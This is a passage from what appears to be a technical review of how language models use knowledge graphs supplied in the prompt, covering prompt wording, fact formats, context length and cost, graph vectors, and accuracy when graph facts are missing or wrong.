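|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 36.1% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| GCR | 40.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| RoG | 54.7% | 24.0% | 67.5% |
| SubgraphRAG | 79.1% | 1.3% | 78.2% |

SubgraphRAG returned about 200 triples per question, nearly all of them useless, but did best because it missed the fewest useful ones. Plan-on-Graph was the most selective and did worst. Cattaneo and colleagues found that it often stopped searching too early, wrongly judging that it had enough information.

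Recall does not fully explain accuracy. The two retrievers left out of the table found even fewer of the needed triples than Plan-on-Graph, yet led to correct answers on 52% and 53% of questions. The test set also favours recall because it includes only questions that GPT-4o mini could answer when given exactly the right triples. Even so, the result agrees with Canedo's, although the setting was much harsher, with real search errors and far more irrelevant material. Smaller models gained less from longer lists.

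### A subgraph for the wrong question

Canedo next gave each model the subgraph of a different question, so that the answer path disappeared altogether. He tried this with both the strict prompt (supplied facts only) and the permissive one. The runs without any facts used either the strict prompt or a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge:

| Facts supplied | Strict | Permissive | "Best of your knowledge" |
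|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 | not run |
| Wrong subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 | not run |
| None | 0.035 | not run | 0.299 |

Parts of the paper describe the 0.299 as a permissive result, but its section on wrong subgraphs shows that it came from the third prompt. Two things therefore changed between the 0.299 and 0.231 results, and Canedo warns that the prompt's wording could account for some or all of the drop.

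The drop from 0.627 to 0.231 is much larger, and the prompt was the same in both cases. The remaining 0.231 comes almost entirely from memory. With the wrong subgraph, a model scored 0.551 on questions it could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

The effect of a wrong subgraph also differed between models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored higher with a wrong subgraph than with none (0.387 against 0.334 for GPT-5), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly all of its score. The change of wording is less likely to explain this difference, because it was the same for every model.

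A refusal and a false answer both get an F1 score of zero. Canedo attributes the F1 of 0.005 under the strict prompt to models declining to answer. For a buyer, a refusal is much better than a confident recommendation based on the wrong file. His substitution removes the right facts without adding any that contradict them, so it does not test false or malicious data.

Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) used a similar control outside question answering in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*. They asked three models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science, giving them either a graph of the problem or a random one, and measured the share of the graph's entities that appeared in each proposal. With the real graph, this share was 29 percentage points higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4 points higher for Llama 3.1 70B and only 1 point higher for Mistral 7B. The measure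 counts mentions, so it is a poor guide to the quality of a proposal, and a model can widen the gap by ignoring the random graph. Proposals written without any graph also contained much of the same material, which the models evidently knew already.

### The grounding instruction without any facts

The largest effect that Canedo attributes to an instruction is in the bottom row of the table. The models scored 0.299 when asked to answer from their own knowledge, but 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts and then told that no facts were available. They scored 0.019 with a reworded version of the strict prompt, so the effect does not depend on the exact wording.

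The models followed the instruction, since they had nothing to answer from. A working system should do the same when a search returns nothing and the company wants answers only from its records. The figure does not measure how much the instruction worsens answers when the search succeeds. The figure matters most for how researchers design experiments, as Canedo learned from his own.

### How a mismatched baseline made the graph look harmful

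Canedo originally concluded that graphs help with short questions and hurt with long ones. He got there by steps that each seemed sensible:

1. He gave the runs with a graph the strict prompt, to make sure that the models read the graph.
2. For the runs without a graph, he removed the facts. He also removed the instruction to use only those facts, which seemed pointless without them.
3. He compared the scores. The graph helped at one and two hops, but appeared to cost 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four.
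4. He took this as evidence that a graph written out as text interferes with multi-hop reasoning.

The models without a graph were free to answer from memory, and the models with one were not. The scores by number of hops show how much this mattered. Canedo does not print the whole third row, but it follows from the differences he reports:

| Prompt and facts | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
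| Strict, correct subgraph | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| Strict, no facts | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Best of your knowledge, no facts | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Permissive, correct subgraph | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.455 | 0.425 |

The false finding that graphs hurt, which Canedo retracted, came from subtracting the third row from the first. Subtracting the second row instead, so that both conditions use the strict prompt, gives a gain at every depth (0.809, 0.521, 0.268 and 0.147). The gain at four hops is based on only 12 questions, seven of which showed no benefit, and is not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

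He did not replace it with a claim that they never do. When the models may use memory in both cases (the third and fourth rows), models given the graph still do worse at four hops, at 0.425 against 0.545. The prompts differ here too, and only four of those subgraphs contained the complete answer. An incomplete graph could still distract a model from something it knows. Testing this would require a run with the permissive prompt and no facts, which Canedo does not have.

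### Comparing results with and without a graph

When a study reports that a graph raised or lowered accuracy, readers should check what instructions the model received without the graph. If only one condition required the model to stick to the supplied facts, the difference in accuracy reflects that instruction as well as the graph.

Matching the prompts fixes that problem but can also mislead. A model told to use only the supplied facts scores almost zero when it is given none, so the gain of 0.809 at one hop is nearly the same as the score with the graph. This gain shows that the models read the graph. But somebody deciding whether to build one would want to know how much it improves on simply asking the model, and that improvement is about 0.70 at one hop and about 0.06 at three hops.

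In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) used a baseline of this second kind, in which the model could answer from memory. They gave four OpenAI models multiple-choice medical questions. On a mixed set, the models answered every question about 24 textbook facts correctly without the graph, so the graph could not improve their scores. On 80 invented facts, they scored between 22% and 33% without the graph, close to guessing among four options, and 100% with it. Most of Canedo's questions concern things that could have been in the models' training data, so with this kind of baseline his gains should be smaller than those a company would see on its own records.

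Differences in scoring can matter as much as differences in prompts. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks its baseline models to answer "based on your knowledge". Because their answers differ in format from the reference answers, another language model judges whether the two match. Both choices are reasonable and neither makes the results wrong, but readers need to know about them to interpret a gap between the baseline and a graph system. Canedo suspects that mismatched prompts are common in published evaluations, but he has not surveyed them.

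### The cost of the strict prompt when the facts are correct

Builders would benefit from knowing whether telling a model to use "only the provided facts" makes its answers worse when those facts are right. The scores of 0.579 under the strict prompt and 0.627 under the permissive one are not enough to answer this.

The strict prompt told models to begin a line with "Answer:", and Canedo's scoring program looked for that line. The permissive prompt asked for no particular format, so models often replied in ordinary sentences. When the program found no "Answer:" line, it searched the free text instead. This search recovered 76 answers, all from permissive runs.

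The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the scorer's second method switched on, and 0.039 higher with it switched off. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same stored answers. More trials would only have measured the scoring program more precisely. Canedo therefore reports no estimate. A fair test would ask for the same format under both prompts, check the scorer on both, and separate the restriction from the request for evidence, which his strict prompt combined.

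*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) meets the first of these conditions, though it uses text passages instead of a graph. Its strict prompt tells the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they seem mistaken. Its soft prompt tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when a document conflicts with well-known facts. Both tell the model to give only a short answer. When the passages were correct, the average accuracy of seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, differed by less than one percentage point between the prompts on each of three datasets. In a separate check on 500 questions, the strict prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 2.4 points and made no significant difference to Qwen3 8B's.

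This suggests that a strict prompt does little harm when the supplied material contains the answer. The result may not apply to Canedo's prompts, because calling documents the primary source is milder than forbidding everything else. The passages also supported the right answer every time, so the model had little to add from memory. A strict prompt is more likely to reduce accuracy when the graph lacks a fact that the model could have supplied. Zhou and colleagues also found that strict prompts made models give up correct answers more often when the supplied material was false.

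### Format, order and ways of asking

Canedo's other experiments kept the prompt's restriction the same and changed how the facts or the task appeared.

| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Best format against worst, one hop | 0.234 |
| Best format against worst, three hops | 0.036 |
| Answer path kept together, not scattered | +0.006 |
| "Think step by step", two to four hops | -0.020 to -0.043 |
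| Evidence before the answer | -0.021 |
| One hop at a time, with only the triples for that hop | 0.520, against 0.578 for the full subgraph |

Among the five formats with readable relation names, the gap at one hop was only 0.021. The three weaker models were more sensitive to format, with an overall gap of 0.160, compared with 0.062 for the three stronger models. Turtle had the highest F1 of the seven formats but the lowest share of genuine citations, at 79.6%.

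Asking for evidence first improved citations by 2.8 points but made answers slightly worse. The step-by-step instruction helped at two hops in a pilot with two models, but not when all six were tested. This may be because at least the two OpenAI models already reason internally before they reply. Breaking a question into single hops did worse, even though each step received exactly the right triples and the previous step's answer. Canedo attributes this to the models losing track of the overall question. An early mistake also affects every later step. The software fixed the steps in advance, so the result does not apply to systems in which the model decides what to look up next.

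### What the hop counts hide

All the one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD, and all the three- and four-hop questions come from QALD, so any difference between short and long questions may be due to the benchmarks. The memory scores are some evidence of this, because they rise from 0.17 at one hop to 0.55 at four, which would be odd if the groups differed only in how many facts the model had to join.

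The hop counts are rough, because Canedo counts the relations in the database query. Of the 43 longer questions, only 11 are chains like the one from V20 to C7 to Birch. Another 17 follow a relation repeatedly, for instance up a hierarchy of classes, and 10 set several conditions on the same thing.

The subgraphs differ even more. In LC-QuAD, 76 of 82 contain every correct answer, compared with only 16 of 43 in QALD. Seven of the other QALD subgraphs belong to questions that ask for a count, which no triple would state, but many are plain failures. The subgraph for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" describes Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, because the software had picked the wrong Alexander. Canedo built these subgraphs from correct queries, so a real retriever, which has no correct query to start from, could do worse.

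These gaps affect the scores he reports for each benchmark, 0.710 for LC-QuAD and 0.270 for QALD, both of which match the strict runs with a graph. On QALD, the models scored about 0.44 from memory alone, averaging the hop scores by number of questions. Comparing 0.270 with that figure would repeat the retracted mistake. The permissive runs with a graph average about 0.45 on QALD, even with the more generous scoring, so these incomplete subgraphs gave the models almost no overall advantage when they could also answer from memory. On LC-QuAD, the same averages are 0.73 with the graph and 0.23 without.

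Missing answers may also explain why format seems to stop mattering on longer questions. If the answer is not in the prompt and the model is allowed to use nothing else, it will fail whether the facts are given in prose or JSON-LD. The small gap between formats at three hops is therefore weak evidence that a builder with complete data could ignore format on multi-hop questions.

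## Tests of length: how many facts fit and how many help

A subgraph can be too large for the context window. Even if it fits, it can make the model less accurate or cost more than a better answer is worth. Larger windows have mostly solved the first problem, but accuracy and cost still depend on the model and on how the software chooses facts.

### How many edges fit in a window

Markowitz and colleagues published token counts for subgraphs of 200 edges, which work out to about 13 tokens per edge for a list of edges and 68 for JSON-LD. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, released in September 2026.

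| Format | Tokens per edge | Edges in 128,000 tokens | Edges in 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of edges | 13.2 | 9,700 | 75,600 |
| YAML | 14.5 | 8,800 | 68,900 |
| JSON | 22.5 | 5,700 | 44,400 |
| Turtle | 40.9 | 3,100 | 24,500 |
| JSON-LD | 67.5 | 1,900 | 14,800 |

These figures are upper limits because they leave no room for an answer. They are also averages, and the length of the JSON-LD version typically varied by about a quarter from one subgraph to the next. Models also split text into tokens differently. Canedo's leaner JSON-LD took about 33 tokens per triple, so twice as many facts would fit.

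The format can determine whether a builder needs to select facts at all. Markowitz and colleagues drew their samples from a 63,313-fact graph of historical countries. As a list of edges, the whole graph would take about 840,000 tokens and fit in the larger window. In their JSON-LD format, it would take 4.3 million tokens and would not fit.

Even tiny graphs used to overflow a model's context window. Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024), in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, could not give Llama 2 three worked examples with graphs of about 20 nodes because its window held only 4,096 tokens. Overflow still happens when people run models on their own hardware. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, ran Gemma 3 27B with a window of 8,192 tokens because their software failed at longer settings. In one condition, each question came with every fact directly linked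 to the entity it asked about, up to 300 facts, and prompts reached 11,000 tokens. Those prompts did not fit in Gemma's window, so the averages for that condition cover only the other six models.

### Long inputs that contain every needed fact

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer prompt lowers accuracy even when it contains all the necessary information. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the necessary information at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

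Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens for the two small open models, Llama and Mistral 7B, and by much more on some tasks. Moving the information next to the question did not prevent the loss. They then masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it but still treated the information as far from the question. Scores fell by 8 to 50 percentage points.

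Scores for larger commercial models fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score did not fall on adding up variables, but it fell by 1 point on general knowledge, 3 on programming and 7 on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0's mathematics score rose by 6 points. The published scores for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for two tasks are identical.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself lowers accuracy, at least when a model only has to look something up. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. When the surrounding filler was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy at that length fell to about 50%. Masking leaves long gaps in position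 that do not occur in training, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary long prompts.

Filling the space with sentences of the same form ("The secret code of the … is …") reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu explains this by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The model gives each token a score s, and the share of attention that goes to the needed fact is:

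a = eˢ / (eˢ + the sum of eˢʲ over all other tokens j)

If the needed fact has an attention score of 8 and a thousand irrelevant tokens each score 0, the fact receives 75% of the attention. If one other item also scores 8, the fact's share falls to 43%. In Liu's trials, the measured share of attention predicted errors far better than length did, but Liu did not manipulate attention to test whether it causes the errors.

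The test was also partly unfair because some of the competing sentences gave the river a different code, and nothing in the prompt showed which code was correct. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such sentences on average, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter prompts that gave the river only one code, accuracy stayed at 97% or above, despite sentences about the codes of other things. A long list of prices for other parts should therefore cause little trouble when a buyer asks for the price of V20, but two different prices for V20 from the same firm would be a problem at any length.

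Liu's results do not completely rule out an effect of length. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the accuracy of the same Qwen model from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found similar variation in accuracy on multiple-choice prompts padded to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models lost a lot of accuracy with certain kinds of padding, especially English text when there were 100 options, but length was not a general obstacle.

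These experiments suggest that long inputs impair a model's ability to look up one fact less than its ability to calculate or reason from it, and that the effect is largest in small models. None of the experiments used models as strong as those now on sale, or inputs near a million tokens. They still give a reason to avoid wordy formats, even when all the facts fit. A subgraph of 400 edges takes about 5,300 tokens as a list and 27,000 as JSON-LD, which is close to the length at which Du and colleagues measured their largest losses.

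Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model copied out the relevant information, then received only that copy and the question in a fresh prompt. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, Mistral's score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so shortening the prompt explains most of the gain, but not all. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a set of long document questions. The remedy fails if the model leaves a needed fact out of its copy.

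### Choosing facts by predicting relations

Software can also shorten the context before the model sees it. SubgraphRAG, the retriever that did best in the comparison by Cattaneo and colleagues, scores every triple for relevance and keeps the highest, 100 of them in the tests below. Jwa and colleagues instead predict which relations a question asks for and keep only the facts found by following them. They call the result a compact sufficient context. For WebQSP, it works as follows:

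1. The software removes the name of the main entity from the question and finds the ten most similar questions in a training set. Each training question comes with a correct database query, which contains a chain of relations.
2. Each of the ten votes for its own chain, and more similar questions count for more.
3. The software takes the chain with the most votes that it can actually follow in the graph from the main entity.
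4. It keeps the facts on every path that matches the chain. It adds the facts needed to test any condition that the similar questions share, such as "male" for a question about a brother.

For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", a chain of two relations, `spouse_s` and `spouse`, gets 89% of the vote. Freebase stores a marriage as an unnamed record linked to both partners, much as the buyer's graph could store an offer linked to a supplier, a part and a price. The first relation leads from Lenin to the record, and the second from the record to Nadezhda Krupskaya. The prompt omits facts about Lenin's birthplace, writings and offices.

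Some test sets use questions built from templates, which allows a simpler method. On PathQuestion, a set of questions about people, the software learns which words signal which relations. It takes the share of training questions containing a word that have a given relation in their answer path, and divides it by the share of all training questions that do. If the ratio is at least 1.3, it links the word to the relation. For example, the relation "ethnicity" is in the answer path for all 15 training questions that contain the word "ethnicity", but for only 2.5% of training questions overall, a ratio of about 40.

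Jwa and colleagues gave the selected facts to seven open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt each time. They also tested ComplexWebQuestions, which extends WebQSP questions with further steps and conditions. The scores are averages over the models, in percent:

| Facts supplied | WebQSP exact match | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | Tokens | Complex exact match | Complex F1 | Tokens |
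|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All direct neighbours, up to 300 (six models) | 24.8 | 51.6 | 39.4 | 6,557 | – | – | – |
| Most similar to the question, as many as in the compact context | 21.6 | 46.9 | 35.3 | 424 | – | – | – |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 facts | 43.9 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 2,139 | 27.0 | 41.5 | 2,067 |
| Compact context | 54.1 | 77.0 | 67.9 | 414 | 27.3 | 40.7 | 505 |
| Path from the question's own correct query | 64.6 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 425 | 35.2 | 51.7 | 468 |

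On WebQSP, the compact context averaged 14.7 facts and improved exact match for all seven models, by 4.6 to 13.0 points. On ComplexWebQuestions, it did about as well as SubgraphRAG's facts while using a quarter of the tokens.

A short prompt was not enough by itself. Facts chosen for their similarity to the question took about as many tokens as the compact context and did worst on WebQSP. Cutting SubgraphRAG's list to the size of the compact context lowered its exact match from 43.9% to 34.6%. Even when the models were given the right relations (bottom row), a third of WebQSP answers were inexact. The graph lacked the correct path for only 8% of the questions, so the models made most of those errors while reading a few relevant facts.

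Stronger models did better with the larger context on ComplexWebQuestions. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 51.2% with SubgraphRAG's facts and 43.6% with the compact context, and Qwen3 32B with reasoning scored 44.4% and 38.7%. A strong model can search 100 facts for an answer, but it cannot recover a fact that the selector left out. The compact context was empty for 18% of those questions because the software found no chain it could follow.

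The method needs a supply of similar questions paired with correct queries (2,826 for WebQSP), and few companies have thousands of annotated questions about their suppliers. When Jwa and colleagues replaced the correct queries with the shortest paths from question to answer, which are easier to obtain, exact match fell to 47.4% on WebQSP and to 22.5% on ComplexWebQuestions, where SubgraphRAG scored 27.0%.

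The test graphs also contained no dates or numbers, so the software could not apply conditions that depend on them. The question "Which qualified supplier is cheapest?" includes such a condition. A chain learned from questions about certificates would find Birch but omit both prices.

### Why Canedo found no effect of size

Canedo's models did about equally well regardless of subgraph size, whereas Jwa and colleagues found that WebQSP scores differed by 10 points between contexts with roughly 15 facts and 100. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the researchers built their contexts differently.

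Canedo's subgraphs all contained the answer path. Jwa and colleagues compared two ways of choosing facts, which also produced different numbers of facts. When they varied only the length of SubgraphRAG's list, the shorter list did worse. Their result on WebQSP therefore shows the value of following the right relations, and the smaller number of facts is partly a by-product of doing so.

Scoring by exact match widened the gap because a list of 100 facts contains many plausible extra names, and one wrong name is enough to fail. On WebQSP, SubgraphRAG's facts led to slightly more Hits than the compact context, so the models often found a correct answer but did not return exactly the right set. The compact context led by 10.2 points in exact match but by 3.4 in F1, which Canedo also used. The exact-match lead also depended on the prompt. It almost vanished with SubgraphRAG's own prompt for two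 of the three largest open models.

Model strength explains some of the rest. Canedo used commercial models, while the seven open models ran in a compressed form and without reasoning. On the full WebQSP test, GPT-5 with reasoning had about the same exact-match score with either context. But GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, both with reasoning, still did 5 to 13 points better with the compact context on PathQuestion and on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. The questions in those two sets follow templates, which makes the relations easy to predict.

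In a smaller test, closer to Canedo's design, Jwa and colleagues added two irrelevant facts to each short chain of family relations. The open models lost between 19% and 56% of their accuracy. Some of the loss may be needless refusals, because the prompt allowed the models to reply that the facts were insufficient. But two extra facts are too few to overload a context window, so weaker models evidently have trouble with nearby facts that look like part of the path.

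Canedo's largest subgraphs were also short by the standards of research on long inputs. Two hundred triples in his prose format take about 2,600 tokens, fewer than the shortest filler that Du and colleagues inserted. His result is therefore not evidence that a strong model would read 20,000 facts as well as 200.

### What the extra facts cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, sending Markowitz and colleagues' 200 edges costs about 2 cents per question as a list and 11 cents as JSON-LD, while sending a million tokens of facts costs $8 per question.

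Prices like these can justify a larger context. On ComplexWebQuestions, SubgraphRAG's facts used about 1,560 more tokens per question than the compact context, or $1.25 per hundred questions. With the larger context, GPT-5 with reasoning answered 7.6 more questions per hundred correctly. If another model improved as much at Anthropic's price, each additional correct answer would cost about 16 cents in input tokens. That is negligible for a purchasing decision but might be too much for a free chatbot.

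Caching can reduce the cost of sending a whole graph. When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store its processing of that text and reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for this reuse. A compact context of 414 tokens, selected anew for each question, costs as much as rereading 16,560 stored tokens, enough to list about 1,250 edges. This comparison leaves out any charge for storing the text and assumes a steady flow of questions. A firm with a small, stable supplier graph might therefore pay no more to send the whole graph each time than to send a few selected facts, and it would avoid the risk of leaving out a fact the model needs. Whether answers improve depends on how well the model handles the longer input.

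### Supplying the graph as vectors

Another way to save tokens is to give the model the graph as vectors instead of text. A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Software can compute vectors from a graph and insert them at the same point. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) does this with a system called GRALAN, which leaves the language model unchanged.

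GRALAN first extracts a subgraph that suits the question. A graph neural network, a small separate model, then gives each entity a vector and updates it from the entity's neighbours:

new hᵢ = W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1 / |Nᵢʳ|) Wᵣhⱼ

Here hᵢ is the vector of entity i, and j runs over the neighbours Nᵢʳ linked to it by relation r. W₀ and Wᵣ are tables of numbers learned in training, with a separate Wᵣ for each relation. In the buyer's graph, V20's new vector would combine its old vector with the average of Alder's and Birch's vectors, after the table for "supplies" has transformed that average. After two rounds, an entity's vector can reflect facts two hops away.

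A further step adjusts the vectors to the question. The language model then receives one vector that summarises the whole subgraph, five for the most relevant entities, four markers and the question. Without the question, the input takes up ten positions, however many triples the subgraph contains. Pirrò reports no token counts, but a single edge in a written list takes more than ten tokens. A small classifier uses the model's internal state at the end to pick an entity from the subgraph as the answer.

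GRALAN, with Flan-T5-XXL as its language model, scored 86.6% on the hardest PathQuestion set, compared with 83.3% for the next best system. It also scored 100% on two- and three-hop film questions, as did TransferNet, an older system. On ComplexWebQuestions it scored 70.2%, slightly above the 67.6% published for a system that explores a graph with GPT-4. Pirrò took the 67.6% figure from another paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

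On four multiple-choice tests, Flan-T5-XXL averaged 65.9% without a graph, 54.0% with triples as text and 85.3% with GRALAN. The comparison with text favors GRALAN, because it had trained on the tasks and the model reading the triples had not. Training the language model itself on the tasks, with no graph, gave 78.2%. Almost all of GRALAN's lead over that result came from one test, on everyday physical knowledge. On the other three, the lead was between 0.3 and 3.7 points.

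Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Textual Context*, provide a fairer comparison of vectors and text. They trained models both with the graph as text and with the graph as vectors. These are the scores of Qwen1.5 14B on two multiple-choice tests:

| Training and input | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no graph | 78.37 | 71.79 |
| No extra training, graph as text | 70.76 | 71.02 |
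| Extra training, no graph | 85.83 | 76.46 |
| Extra training, graph as text | 85.59 | 77.18 |
| Extra training, graph as vectors | 86.32 | 77.95 |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. When both versions were trained, vectors were less than one point ahead of text, so their main practical benefit is probably the shorter input. To use them, a builder has to train and maintain an encoder and needs access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services generally do not offer.

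The greater loss is readability. A person can still inspect the subgraph before GRALAN encodes it, but cannot tell which of its facts the handful of vectors retains. The language model has no triples to quote, so Canedo's check of whether cited facts occur in the prompt is impossible. Pirrò describes the classifier's probabilities as a form of interpretability. The buyer could see from them how strongly the system favors Birch, but not that the reason is a certificate.

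The classifier rules out invented firms because it can only choose entities from the subgraph. In its standard form, it must choose one even if no supplier qualifies. It has a separate row of weights for each entity, so adding a supplier to the graph would require a new row and further training. If the facts were supplied as text instead, the buyer could add the new supplier's triples and ask again.

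## Tests with missing, wrong and contradictory facts

The experiments so far mostly supplied correct facts, but real graphs have outdated prices, missing certificates and records that belong to another firm. Canedo swapped whole subgraphs but added no false facts about the question. Other researchers have damaged individual facts, which is closer to what goes wrong in a company's database.

### Open-ended questions over a damaged graph

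*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces OKGQA, a benchmark of questions that need paragraph-length answers, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. The facts come from DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia. For each question, software collected all graph edges within two hops of the entities mentioned and cut them from about 8,200 to 152 on average. The model then received selected triples, selected paths or one connected subgraph.

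Two scores measure hallucination. FActScore splits an answer into single claims and gives the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE does the same with Google searches. These are the results for GPT-4o with an undamaged graph, in percent:

| Supplied to the model | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Nothing, with step-by-step reasoning | 54.3 | 80.1 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 |
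| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Connected subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 |

The connected subgraph cut unsupported claims by nearly half, as measured by both FActScore and SAFE. FActScore favors the graph because it and DBpedia both rely on Wikipedia, but SAFE searches the wider web.

Sui and colleagues then damaged a growing share of the edges in four ways. Applied to the buyer's graph, each would change the record of Birch's certificate as follows:

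| Damage | `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` becomes |
|---|---|
| Edge deletion | nothing |
| Edge rewiring | `(Birch, holdsValid, Alder)` |
| Relation swapping with `(Alder, supplies, V20)` | `(Birch, supplies, C7)`, and Alder "holds" V20 |
| Relation replacement, with a plausible wrong relation | `(Birch, requires, C7)` |

A partly damaged graph still reduced hallucination. With triples or paths, the FActScore stayed above that of step-by-step reasoning without a graph until about half the edges were damaged, or about 40% when the damage consisted of replaced relations. The connected subgraph was more robust than either. Sui and colleagues point out that a graph like Wikidata, which many volunteers correct, is unlikely to have that much damage.

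A buyer should not treat 40% or 50% as a safe level of error. The scores average over many claims in long answers, so one false claim barely lowers them, whereas the choice between Alder and Birch depends on a single triple. The models had also learned a good deal about Nixon in training and could ignore a garbled fact about him, but they have no such background on Birch. Finally, none of the four methods adds an edge, so no single change they make to the buyer's ten triples could produce `(Alder, holdsValid, C7)`, which would be the most harmful error.

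### Are larger models more easily misled?

Dai and colleagues also damaged their subgraphs, by deleting between 10% and 90% of the entities or replacing them with unrelated ones. They concluded that larger models are less robust, because ChatGPT lost more points than the two Vicuna models. These are the exact-match scores on KQAPro with replaced entities:

| Model | Undamaged | 50% replaced | 90% replaced | Points lost | Share of score lost |
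|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.03 | 41.33 | 19.77 | 34.26 | 63% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.75 | 27.88 | 14.90 | 17.85 | 55% |
| Vicuna 7B | 27.63 | 21.87 | 9.82 | 17.81 | 64% |

The last column weakens the conclusion. ChatGPT had more points to lose because it started with a higher score, and it lost about the same share of that score as the smallest model did. The pattern on LC-QuAD 2.0 is similar, with losses of 65%, 59% and 64%.

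Dai and colleagues also concluded that false facts do more harm than missing ones, but the difference was mostly under two points on the two larger datasets. Random replacements are often absurd, so the models may have lost points mainly because the right entity was missing.

Later studies disagree about the effect of model size, and they used text rather than triples. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models questions in science and programming with either true or false context. False context lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 2.2 percentage points and Qwen3 235B's by 10.8. The larger model also lost a larger share of its score. In the older Qwen2.5 family, every size lost about 15% of its score. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, though its replies averaged only 45 tokens, which left little room to examine the premise in writing. Larger models corrected the false premise more often, but not often enough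 to make up for the greater loss.

Two other studies found that larger models can be easier to mislead. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters gave more credence to false claims backed by invented evidence than one with 32 billion. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that resistance to misleading context mostly declined with size among Qwen3 base models, mainly because of misleading worked examples in the prompt.

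In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for plain false statements. They put a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question and measured how much it raised the model's score for "Munich". The effect was four times weaker in a model with 13 billion parameters than in one with 111 million, but a random, meaningless word had more than twice as much effect on the larger model as on the smaller one. These were small, older models that were not trained to follow instructions, but the result for false statements fits the finding of Fouilhé and colleagues that larger models answer from memory more often.

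The kind of falsehood therefore seems to matter more than model size alone. A large model can reject a bare statement that contradicts a fact it has learned well, but it may accept a technical or well-argued falsehood.

### Which missing facts matter

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, tested whether it matters where in the graph a fact is missing. They took 1,050 questions that came with supporting triples and removed up to 30% of the edges by one of four rules. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, and the change after each removal:

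| Edges removed | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Next to the question's entities, but not the answer | -3.0 | -1.2 | +0.5 | -1.6 |
| With the most frequent relations | -7.4 | -5.5 | -4.0 | -3.8 |
| At random | -11.1 | -6.7 | -6.1 | -5.4 |
| Nearest the answer | -21.3 | -17.0 | -15.8 | -13.3 |

The larger Qwen model lost less than the smaller one under every rule, which is further evidence against a simple link between size and fragility. Wang and colleagues tested nine other systems, including trained graph models and agents that explore the graph. These also lost the most when the edges nearest the answer were missing.

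The small losses near the question's entities can be misleading. If `(V20, requires, C7)` is missing, a model asked which supplier holds the required certificate may still answer "Birch" because the prompt includes the fact that Birch holds C7. That answer would be scored as correct, although nothing in the prompt now connects C7 with V20.

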